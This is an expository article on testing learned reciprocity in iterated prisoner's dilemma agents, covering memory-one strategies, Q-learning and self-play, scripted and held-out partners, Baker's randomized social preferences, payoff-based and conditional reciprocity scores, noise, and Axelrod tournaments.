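# Testing learned reciprocity against hand-coded and held-out partners

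## Repeated games, reciprocity and held-out partners

Reciprocity means making one's cooperation depend on whether the partner has cooperated. It is among the best-known explanations of how cooperation can last between self-interested individuals. Biologists, economists and computer scientists often study it in the same small model, the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers train software agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and some of those agents learn to cooperate with their training partners. To find out how an agent would treat unfamiliar partners, experimenters pair it with held-out partners, meaning players it never met in training. Some are scripted partners, whose rule of play a person wrote by hand. Others are agents from a separate training run, and pairing an agent with these is called cross-play. The difference between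 an agent's results with its training partners and with held-out ones is its generalization gap.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without consulting each other. In each cell below, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
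|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the most common values in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Other values work just as well if they keep the same order (exploiting a cooperator scores highest, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then being exploited) and if mutual cooperation scores more per round than taking turns exploiting each other. With the values used here, players who take turns average 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

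Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the motive to defect against a cooperator greed and the motive to defect against a defector fear. The prisoner's dilemma contains both. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone.

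Repetition changes this, though only if the players cannot foresee the last round. When they can, defection is safe in that round because the other player has no chance to retaliate. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, a tutorial from the documentation of a game-theory software library, shows this effect in a two-round game. It simulates a population containing all 32 possible deterministic strategies, in which strategies that earn more become more common. The average payoff settles at 1 a round, the payoff of mutual defection.

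In an open-ended game, a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 sets how much future payoffs count. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. The discount factor can also represent the probability that play continues after each round. For example, Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, stopped each training game with probability 0.1 after every round, which amounts to δ = 0.9 and an average length of ten rounds.

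Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Always cooperating with it is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the first round earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, is a weaker deterrent than grim trigger because a defector can restore cooperation by accepting one round of retaliation. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. The defection is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger can sustain cooperation but tit-for-tat cannot.

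Cooperation is still not inevitable. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone, and the folk theorem shows that the open-ended game has infinitely many equilibria. Theory therefore allows patient players to cooperate, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium a pair of learning agents will reach.

### Six basic strategies

Much of the literature uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such a strategy, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, CD means that the player itself cooperated and the partner defected, and DC the reverse.

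| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) lists all of these vectors except grim trigger's, which it describes in words. The one-round form of grim trigger, which cooperates only after CC, appears in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026). That form matches the verbal rule as long as every move comes out as intended. A k-strikes version, which waits for k defections, has to count them, so five numbers cannot describe it.

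Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are of interest largely because of how they handle mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two then take turns defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5 each. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with probability q, where 0 < q < 1, so the cycle eventually ends. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. With the payoffs used here, this response is slightly too weak to deter deliberate defection. A deliberate defector collects 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, and comes out ahead for every δ below 1 because 5 + δ exceeds 3 + 3δ. Win-stay lose-shift sustains cooperation as a strict equilibrium only where the temptation to defect is smaller.

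Two memory-one players form a Markov chain with four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. For example, the probability of moving from CD to CC is the first player's probability of cooperating after CD times the second player's probability of cooperating after DC. One can therefore calculate each player's expected payoff exactly from the ten probabilities that define the two strategies.

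### How agents learn, and why they often learn to defect

A reinforcement learner starts with an arbitrary policy (a rule from what it observes to what it does) and changes it in the light of the rewards that follow. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, its running estimate of the discounted payoff from taking a in s. After each round it moves the estimate a little way towards what it has just experienced:

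Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the payoff received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks at random to keep exploring. With one round of memory there are four situations and two actions, so everything the agent has learned is in a table of eight numbers. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

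In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself or against agents it trained with. *LOQA* (2024) presents a training method for social dilemmas in which a single agent trains against itself, with stored earlier versions mixed in to vary its opponents.

The simplest arrangement is independent learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this assumption holds when the other player's policy is fixed but not when that player is also learning. Independent learning also pushes both players towards defection. Early in training the partner moves more or less at random, so defecting earns 3 a round on average (the mean of 5 and 1) and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and after that cooperating earns 0 instead of 1. Unless its partner already reciprocates,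 an agent doesn't discover that cooperation pays, and neither agent has had a chance to learn to reciprocate. According to Baker, a learner does come to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player, but two learners often converge on mutual defection.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, measured the effect over 50 training runs. Mutual cooperation scored −1 a round and mutual defection −2, and the independent learners ended at −1.98.

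Later work indicates that mutual defection is a common outcome but not an inevitable one. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift under suitable conditions, although the proof depends on their learning in self-play. Meylahn and Schäfer studied separate Q-learners that keep exploring and so never settle. They found ranges of payoffs and learning parameters in which the pair spends more time in cooperative strategies than in defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) still describes failure to cooperate as frequent, and adds that differences in learning rate within a population can determine whether the result is unconditional defection or nearly full cooperation.

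### What a self-play score leaves open

If two copies of a trained agent cooperate in every round, the record of their play gives evidence about only two of the five probabilities, those for the first round and for the round after CC. The agents never reach CD, DC or DD, so the other three probabilities could be anything. Eight deterministic memory-one strategies cooperate in the first round and after CC, including always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. All eight produce the same record and the same perfect score when paired with a copy of themselves. The same problem arises with longer memories. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) uses "nice" for strategies that are never the first to defect. Any two nice strategies, however elaborate, will cooperate in every round as long as neither makes a mistake.

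The differences are large with an unfamiliar partner. Against a constant defector, always cooperate earns 0 a round while the defector earns 5. For that reason, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) rejects unconditional cooperation as a goal of learning. It reserves the term reciprocity-based cooperation for agents that cooperate if and only if others do. Some training schemes nevertheless produce unconditional cooperation. *Kant-Q* (2026) includes Q-learners whose reward is the average of both players' payoffs. That average is 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when one defects and 1 when both do. These learners cooperate because doing so gives them a higher reward whichever move the other player makes.

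Training can also weaken reciprocity after it has appeared. Once a pair cooperates steadily, neither agent retaliates, so no reward reinforces retaliation. In LOQA's experiments, the games became uniformly cooperative over time, and the agent became less likely to retaliate after a defection. Evolutionary game theorists call a similar process neutral drift. In a population of reciprocators, unconditional cooperators do just as well and can spread by chance, until defectors arrive and exploit them.

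A low self-play score is also inconclusive. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes agents that learned tit-for-tat, except that they defect in the first round. Two copies of such an agent repeat each other's opening defection forever and look like agents that always defect, but a partner's best strategy against one of them in a long game is to always cooperate. Results in self-play and against a fixed partner can also differ when agents defect by mistake. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies an agent that estimates from past play whether its partner means harm. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, accidental defections disrupt cooperation only briefly. When two copies of the agent play each other, one may wrongly suspect the other and retaliate. The other correctly interprets the retaliation as hostile, and cooperation can collapse.

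### Three questions for a test

A test of reciprocity can separately measure whether an agent cooperates with a partner who cooperates, stops cooperating when the partner defects, and resumes cooperating when the partner does. A short sequence of partner moves is enough to tell the deterministic strategies apart, such as six moves fixed in advance as C C D D C C.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
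|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Partner's moves* | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |

In the first three rounds, only always defect behaves differently from the other strategies. In the fourth, always cooperate does not respond to the partner's defection, which distinguishes it from grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Those two first differ in the sixth round, one round after the partner resumes cooperating.

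Win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation in round 5 because both players defected in round 4, before the partner has made any cooperative move it could respond to. If the partner had defected only once, win-stay lose-shift would have kept defecting after the partner resumed cooperating, and from round 4 it would have been indistinguishable from grim trigger. Against a constant defector, it cooperates every other round. The answers to the second and third questions for this strategy therefore depend on how long the partner defects, and a test with one fixed provocation can misclassify it.

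Published measures do not always separate the questions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often each language model cooperates after the opponent cooperated and how often it does so after the opponent defected. These rates cover the first two questions, but the first rate pools rounds after CC with rounds after DC, and the third question is about the rounds after DC. A grim-trigger player whose partner defected once and then returned to cooperating would get a low first rate, although it had rewarded every cooperative move up to the defection.

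### Reciprocity by design and reciprocity from training

Some agents reciprocate because a designer made them do so. In the simplest case, such as tit-for-tat, the designer writes the whole rule by hand. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that trains one policy to cooperate and another to defect, then uses a hand-coded rule to switch between them. The paper's own "imitator" agents have reciprocity built into their reward, which falls in proportion to the squared difference between their own measured niceness and their partner's. These agents learn how to match their partner, but the designer chose matching as their goal.

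Foerster and colleagues object that reciprocity "directly coded" into an algorithm limits its generality, and they aimed for reciprocity that arises from self-interest. Each of their agents maximizes its own payoff while accounting for how its moves will change the partner's next learning step. Pairs of these agents averaged −1.06 a round, compared with −1.98 for independent learners, and most ended up close to tit-for-tat. Baker instead varied, from game to game, how much of each other's reward the agents shared and how certain they were of it. The trained agents cooperated with their own copies even in the original, selfish game. Since that could have been naive cooperation, he also tested them against a partner that always cooperates and one that always defects.

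A designed reciprocator is useful as a measuring instrument because researchers can read its rule directly, at least when someone wrote all of it. They have to infer a learned policy's rule from how it plays, and even a visible pattern of reward and punishment needs careful interpretation. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a dispute among economists over pricing algorithms that seem to punish price cuts. Critics argue that the apparent punishment may be an artefact of how the algorithms stop exploring as training goes on.

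## Scripted partners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and how replies are scored

Researchers usually test how a trained agent treats unfamiliar partners by stopping its training and pairing it with scripted partners, or bots. Not every scripted partner is held out, because some agents train against them. *Learning through Probing* (2018), for example, trained several kinds of learner directly against strategies from political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

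### What each bot can reveal

The table gives the number of defections in ten error-free rounds for six possible agents (rows) against six bots (columns). The bots in the last two columns change their behaviour after round 5.

| Agent under test | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Cooperate, then defect | Defect, then cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
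| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Tit-for-tat, defecting first | 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

An always-cooperate bot exposes greed, since an agent can exploit it without retaliation. It doesn't test whether the agent's own cooperation is conditional, and four of the six agents play identically against it. An always-defect bot exposes naive cooperation, but an agent that always defects gets a perfect record against it. Because this bot never cooperates, agents also have no opportunity to forgive it.

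The tit-for-tat and grim-trigger bots never defect against an agent that is never the first to defect, so both columns contain zeros for four agents, including the unconditional cooperator. These bots do expose unprovoked defection. The agent in the last row opens with a defection and then falls into alternating retaliation with the tit-for-tat bot. The grim-trigger bot responds by defecting for the rest of the game, so from round 2 onwards the test is the same as one with an always-defect bot.

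Lenient bots test whether an agent exploits forgiveness, but how to interpret the result depends on how lenient the bot is. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, consider an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating against generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q. The agent earns 5 when it defects, because the bot is responding to a cooperative move, and an average of 3q when it cooperates. Its mean payoff, (5 + 3q)/2, exceeds the 3 from steady cooperation when q is above 1/3. Above that threshold, an agent that defects has found a better reply than steady cooperation, and its behavior shows little about how it treats firmer partners. Tit-for-two-tats is even easier to exploit because it retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an agent that defects every other round goes unpunished and averages 4.

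A bot that switches from cooperation to defection tests whether the agent withdraws established cooperation. The reverse switch is the only one of the six columns that separates tit-for-tat (5 defections) from grim trigger (9). Win-stay lose-shift defects seven times if that bot switches after round 5, but twice if it switches after round 4.

### Baker's test of randomized social preferences

Baker used only the always-cooperate and always-defect bots in his two-player test. His training method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), assigns the agents to random groups at the start of each game. Members of a group receive a randomly weighted mix of one another's rewards. With two players, the agents are ungrouped in half the games, and each then plays for its own reward.

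The agents observed the weights only through random noise. The noise level differed between agents, up to a maximum called σmax, so one agent could know much better than the other whether they were on the same side. Baker hypothesized that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend or a foe must base its actions on how the partner plays. He compared this with training a learner against an even mixture of always-defect and tit-for-tat players, which would teach it to respond to its partner's behavior. Ordinary self-play that settles into mutual defection lacks that variety. In every game, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version of itself.

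Mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 4 and being exploited −2. The agents had neural networks with memory and observed both players' last moves and the round number, but not when the game would end. For the evaluation, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise and fixed the length at exactly ten rounds. He reported averages over ten training runs with 90% confidence intervals. (How far individual runs differ is a separate problem.)

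Agents trained without RUSP ended in mutual defection. Cooperation between copies of a RUSP agent appeared earlier in training when σmax was higher. The RUSP agents defected more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator, so their cooperation was not naive. This difference was more stable when training included some uncertainty about the weights.

Baker then examined indirect reciprocity, in which an agent responds to how someone has treated others. He trained groups of three agents in games averaging 20 rounds. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played while the third watched. In a test called Hold Out, he replaced one agent with a bot that always cooperated or always defected. The agent being tested only watched until the last round, when it played the bot. Agents usually matched the bot's behaviour, although they had only seen it play against someone else.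 Agents trained selfishly, or with no uncertainty, never learned to do this.

In the Prior Rapport test, an agent played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, watched that partner play an always-defect bot, and then played both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the bot. This is hard because a partner that plays well has just defected against the bot, so an agent that punished every defection it saw would punish the partner too. In some runs, the agents cooperated up to 60% more with the partner than with the bot, but only when training combined uncertainty with frequent play against earlier versions of themselves.

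Baker also ran ablations, which remove one part of the training to test whether it matters. When both agents received the same noisy view of the weights, they ended in mutual defection. When their views were equally noisy but different, they learned to cooperate with each other but often kept cooperating with the always-defect bot too. Those agents would have seemed successful if they had been scored only in self-play. Removing the earlier versions from training made reciprocity much less stable.

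### The defection difference

Baker's comparison amounts to a score, the number of times an agent defects against an always-defect bot minus the number of times it defects against an always-cooperate bot. Over ten rounds, the score is 9 for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, 5 for win-stay lose-shift, and 0 for both unconditional strategies. The highest possible average is 9, because an agent makes its first move before it knows anything about the bot.

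Neither bot ever switches from defecting to cooperating, so the score can't distinguish agents that forgive from agents that punish permanently. Baker's two-player results are therefore evidence that the agents withdraw cooperation from a defector, but they don't show whether the agents would cooperate again if that partner stopped defecting.

In one experiment, Baker varied how equally agents in a group shared rewards. He used the score to label a policy reciprocal if it defected at least once more against always defect than against always cooperate. By that rule, reciprocity never emerged when agents shared rewards equally and knew it for certain. The threshold is very low, since an agent that defects ten times against always defect and nine times against always cooperate also counts as reciprocal.

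Baker's payoffs imply a sensible threshold for Δ, the defection difference over ten rounds. A partner who always cooperates receives 2 when the agent cooperates and −2 when it defects, while a partner who always defects receives 4 and 0. Each cooperative move by the agent therefore raises the partner's payoff by 4, and each cooperative move by the partner lowers its own payoff by 2. Over ten rounds, a partner who always cooperates earns 4Δ − 20 more than one who always defects, so it gains by cooperating only if Δ is above 5. This gain from cooperating is 16 against tit-for-tat and 0 against win-stay lose-shift. At Δ = 1 it is −16, so the label includes agents against which a partner does much worse by cooperating.

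Chance can also produce a difference of one. An agent that chose its moves by coin toss would meet the threshold about 41% of the time if the experimenter compared a single ten-round game against each bot. Averaging over many games removes this problem, but the threshold is still low. The label matters less for Baker's main experiment, where he plotted the defections against both bots.

### Scores based on payoff

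*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) scores agents by what they and their partners earn. S₁(X, Y) is the first player's average reward when it uses strategy X and its partner uses Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average reward. C is a purely cooperative policy, and D is a purely defecting one.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)
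- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is the score a strategy X gets against a copy of itself. Safety is X's score against a defector minus the score another defector would get, so a large negative value means that defectors exploit X. IncentC is how much a partner gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting.

One of the test games was Coins, in which two players move around a small grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. One strategy tested, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, switches between a trained cooperative policy and a trained defecting one depending on how much its partner has gained by deviating. Two copies averaged 63 points each, so its SelfMatch is 63, close to the 68 of two pure cooperators. It earned −14 against a defector, while another defector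 earned 2 against the same opponent, so its Safety is −14 − 2 = −16. A cooperative partner earned 65 against it and a defector earned 32, so its IncentC is 65 − 32 = 33. A pure cooperator had a Safety of −58 and an IncentC of −41.

In the same game, Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of grim trigger scored 2, 0 and −59, almost exactly the same as pure defection. It treated any move that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen as a defection, so it soon began punishing partners who had done no harm.

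Applying the three scores to ten rounds with Baker's payoffs allows a direct comparison with his measure.

| Strategy | Defection difference | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 20 | −2 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 20 | −2 | 16 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, defecting first | 9 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

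The two unconditional strategies have the same defection difference but different SelfMatch and Safety scores. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same scores in every column. The reciprocator that defects first and the agent that always defects have the same SelfMatch score but different IncentC scores.

Payoff scores are useful in games such as Coins, where no single move counts as cooperation or defection, but they also measure things other than reciprocity. An agent that is slow to reach coins will score low however consistently it reciprocates. The scores also change with the game's payoffs, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. In Baker's game, reducing the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 3 would raise IncentC for win-stay lose-shift from 0 to 5.

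Safety tests an agent against only one form of exploitation, constant defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also trained a new selfish learner against each fixed agent in Coins, to see whether it could find another way to exploit the agent. The learners came to exploit a pure cooperator but to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. This tests an agent more thoroughly than playing it against any bot, but it needs a full training run for each agent.

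### Scores based on conditional behaviour

The alternative is to measure directly how an agent's moves depend on its partner's. For strategies that react only to the partner's last move, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* defines the degree of reciprocity as r = p − q, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after it defected, respectively. Tit-for-tat has r = 1 and both unconditional strategies have r = 0. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, cooperating with such a strategy increases the player's long-run payoff only when r exceeds c/b. Baker's game has b = 4 and c = 2, so the threshold is 1/2, which agrees with the requirement that Δ exceed 5 in ten rounds.

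Many strategies also depend on the player's own last move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses three contrasts to separate this influence from that of the partner's last move. In the formulas below, p is the probability of cooperating after the outcome shown in its subscript, which lists the agent's own move first.

- Reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]
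- Persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]
- Matching = ½[(p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC)]

Persistence is the tendency to repeat one's own move, and matching is the tendency to cooperate after both players made the same move. Tit-for-tat scores 1, 0 and 0 on the three contrasts, while the one-round form of grim trigger scores ½ on each. The contrasts therefore distinguish these two strategies, which have the same defection difference and the same three payoff scores.

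Win-stay lose-shift scores 0 for reciprocity and 1 for matching, even though its defection difference is 5. The discrepancy arises because play against Baker's bots never reaches DC, where this strategy would keep defecting against a cooperative partner. Against a constant cooperator it stays at CC, and against a constant defector it moves between CD and DD.

Han and colleagues applied the contrasts to five commercial language models, each playing ten-round games against a copy of itself. Persistence was stronger than reciprocity in all five, and reciprocity was negative in one of them, Qwen3. A run of cooperation may therefore be due more to habit than to what the partner does. They also warn against using p_CD − p_DC to measure reciprocity, because it equals persistence minus reciprocity and can make a persistent agent that reciprocates look as though it doesn't.

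*SODE* (2026), another study of language models, keeps the form of Baker's comparison but uses subtler partners. It subtracts the cooperation rate with extortionate partners from the rate with generous ones. Extortionate strategies cooperate often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keep the larger share of the gains. A second measure records how far an agent's cooperation drops after a partner exploits it. Because these partners respond to the agent, two agents in the same test may face quite different numbers of defections, which may partly explain a difference in their scores.

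All conditional scores require enough rounds after each of the four outcomes, but steady cooperation produces only one of them, mutual cooperation. An experimenter can produce the other three by forcing a deviation or by allowing errors.

### What errors do to tit-for-tat, and to a test

In this example, both players use tit-for-tat and the first defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
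|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D |
| Second player | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

When one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, the defection passes back and forth between them until another error occurs. If that error turns a cooperative move into a defection, both agents then defect every round. If it turns a defection into cooperation, they return to full cooperation. Constant mutual defection therefore takes two mistaken defections, although Baker writes that tit-for-tat agents "will defect forever" after an error.

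Making errors rarer does not raise the long-run payoff of two tit-for-tat players. When each player's moves go wrong with a small probability ε, the payoff formula in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies* reduces to (b − c)ε/(2ε), or (b − c)/2 a round. The error rate cancels because rarer errors start fewer runs of retaliation but also end fewer of them. With Baker's payoffs, each player averages 1 a round instead of the 2 they would get without errors. Their degree of reciprocity is 1 − 2ε, which is close to its maximum. Payoff and conditional scores can therefore differ sharply for the same pair of agents, and an overall cooperation rate of one half may come from two strict reciprocators.

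Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three remedies: generosity, contrition (accepting punishment for one's own mistaken defection) and win-stay lose-shift, which they call Pavlov.

Errors are also useful to a tester because they expose a cooperative agent to defections it would not otherwise encounter. If an always-cooperate bot slips once, in round 3 of ten, a tit-for-tat agent defects once in reply, a grim-trigger agent defects seven times, and an unconditional cooperator never defects. Scheduling the slip is more efficient than relying on random errors. At an error rate of 5%, about 60% of ten-round games contain no slip by the bot, and a game needs 59 rounds for a 95% chance of at least one.

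Noise also raises the question of how an agent should treat an unconditional cooperator. Baker's score penalizes any defection against one. By contrast, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, require a good strategy to exploit unconditional cooperators, to guard against neutral drift. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) similarly recommends some greed after DC. Yi and colleagues also require that two copies of the strategy return to cooperation after an error and that no partner can exploit it repeatedly.

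No memory-one strategy meets all three of their conditions. Only four of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds do, and these four differ in just two situations. Yi and colleagues select one that plays tit-for-tat until it makes its own error. It then does the opposite of its partner's last move until both players cooperate again or the partner has defected twice in a row while it cooperated. Two copies playing each other are cooperating again by the third round after an error. Against an unconditional cooperator, a single error by the strategy makes it defect every round until another error interrupts it. If it opens by cooperating and neither side makes an error, it plays exactly as tit-for-tat does against every bot in the first table.

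## Axelrod tournaments and strategy libraries as test pools

A few hand-picked bots can test only the behaviour the experimenter thought to look for. A tournament provides a larger set of partners, written by many people, each trying to win. These tournaments are modelled on two computer competitions that Robert Axelrod reported in 1980.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod invited academics and members of the public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines, to submit programs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 entries in the first tournament and 63 in the second. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a player that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod ranked programs by their average score over all their matches. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol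 Rapoport, won both tournaments, although it never outscores its partner in a match.

Matches in the first tournament lasted 200 rounds, and the players knew this. For the second, Axelrod drew five match lengths at random, kept them secret and used the same five for every pair. His report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308) but gives the average as 151, so the fifth would be 156. He attributed tit-for-tat's success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple.

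Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times using the entries' original Fortran code. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem random or very hostile. Axelrod's published ranking came from a single tournament, which could easily have had another winner.

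The rerun also exposed a bug in the program that had come second. The program did not reset a counter between matches, so its play could depend on an earlier opponent. The repaired version came 12th.

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost. Knight (2021), in *Axelrod Documentation*, rebuilds the entries from his written descriptions and finds that tit-for-tat typically does not win. Each of three random seeds gave a different winner.

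A large pool may also be less informative than its size suggests. Axelrod found that scores against five of the entries predicted 97.9% of the variation in overall scores, and the figure in the reruns was 95.7%. The pool was also unusually cooperative. The average cooperation rate was 75%, and many entrants knew the first tournament's results and had designed their programs to do well with tit-for-tat.

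### A tournament of four strategies

A tournament small enough to work out by hand shows how much the winner depends on the pool. The table gives each of four strategies' average payoff per round against each possible opponent over ten rounds. The alternator cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Alternator | Tit-for-tat, defecting first |
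|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Always defect | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Knight runs the tournament with one copy of each of the four strategies and no matches between a strategy and itself. The unconditional defector wins with an average of 2.6 points a round, mostly because it earns 5 a round from the unconditional cooperator. It would win at any match length, because over n rounds it averages (7 + 8/n)/3 and tit-for-tat averages (7 − 1/n)/3.

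The result reverses when each strategy also plays a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's tournaments. The next table shows the averages, and its last two rows each add one more opponent.

| Pool | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four, without self-matches | 2.00 | **2.60** | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The four, with self-matches | 2.25 | 2.20 | **2.48** | **2.48** |
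| … plus an alternator | 2.10 | 2.36 | 2.44 | **2.52** |
| … plus tit-for-tat, defecting first | 2.34 | 1.96 | **2.48** | 2.24 |

Neither newcomer wins, but the winner among the other strategies depends on which newcomer is added. Grim trigger gains from the alternator because it keeps exploiting the alternator's cooperative moves. It loses out against the tit-for-tat player that defects first, because the two soon settle into mutual defection. The four strategies follow the same rules in every row, so a tournament rank is little evidence of an agent's reciprocity unless one also knows who else was playing.

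### The Axelrod library

Most large tournaments now use Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies with code for running matches. Axelrod-Python's *Welcome to the documentation for the Axelrod Python library* lists 243 strategies, and *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post from the project, reports more than 250. The library labels each strategy by how many past rounds it uses, whether it acts at random and whether it requires the match length.

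The project publishes results for three kinds of tournament. In a standard tournament, every match has the same fixed number of rounds. A noisy tournament also flips each move with a small probability. In a tournament with probabilistic endings, each match has a fixed probability of ending after each round. The software reports each player's score and how often the player cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD. An experimenter can use those four rates to measure reciprocity in the same matches that determine the ranking.

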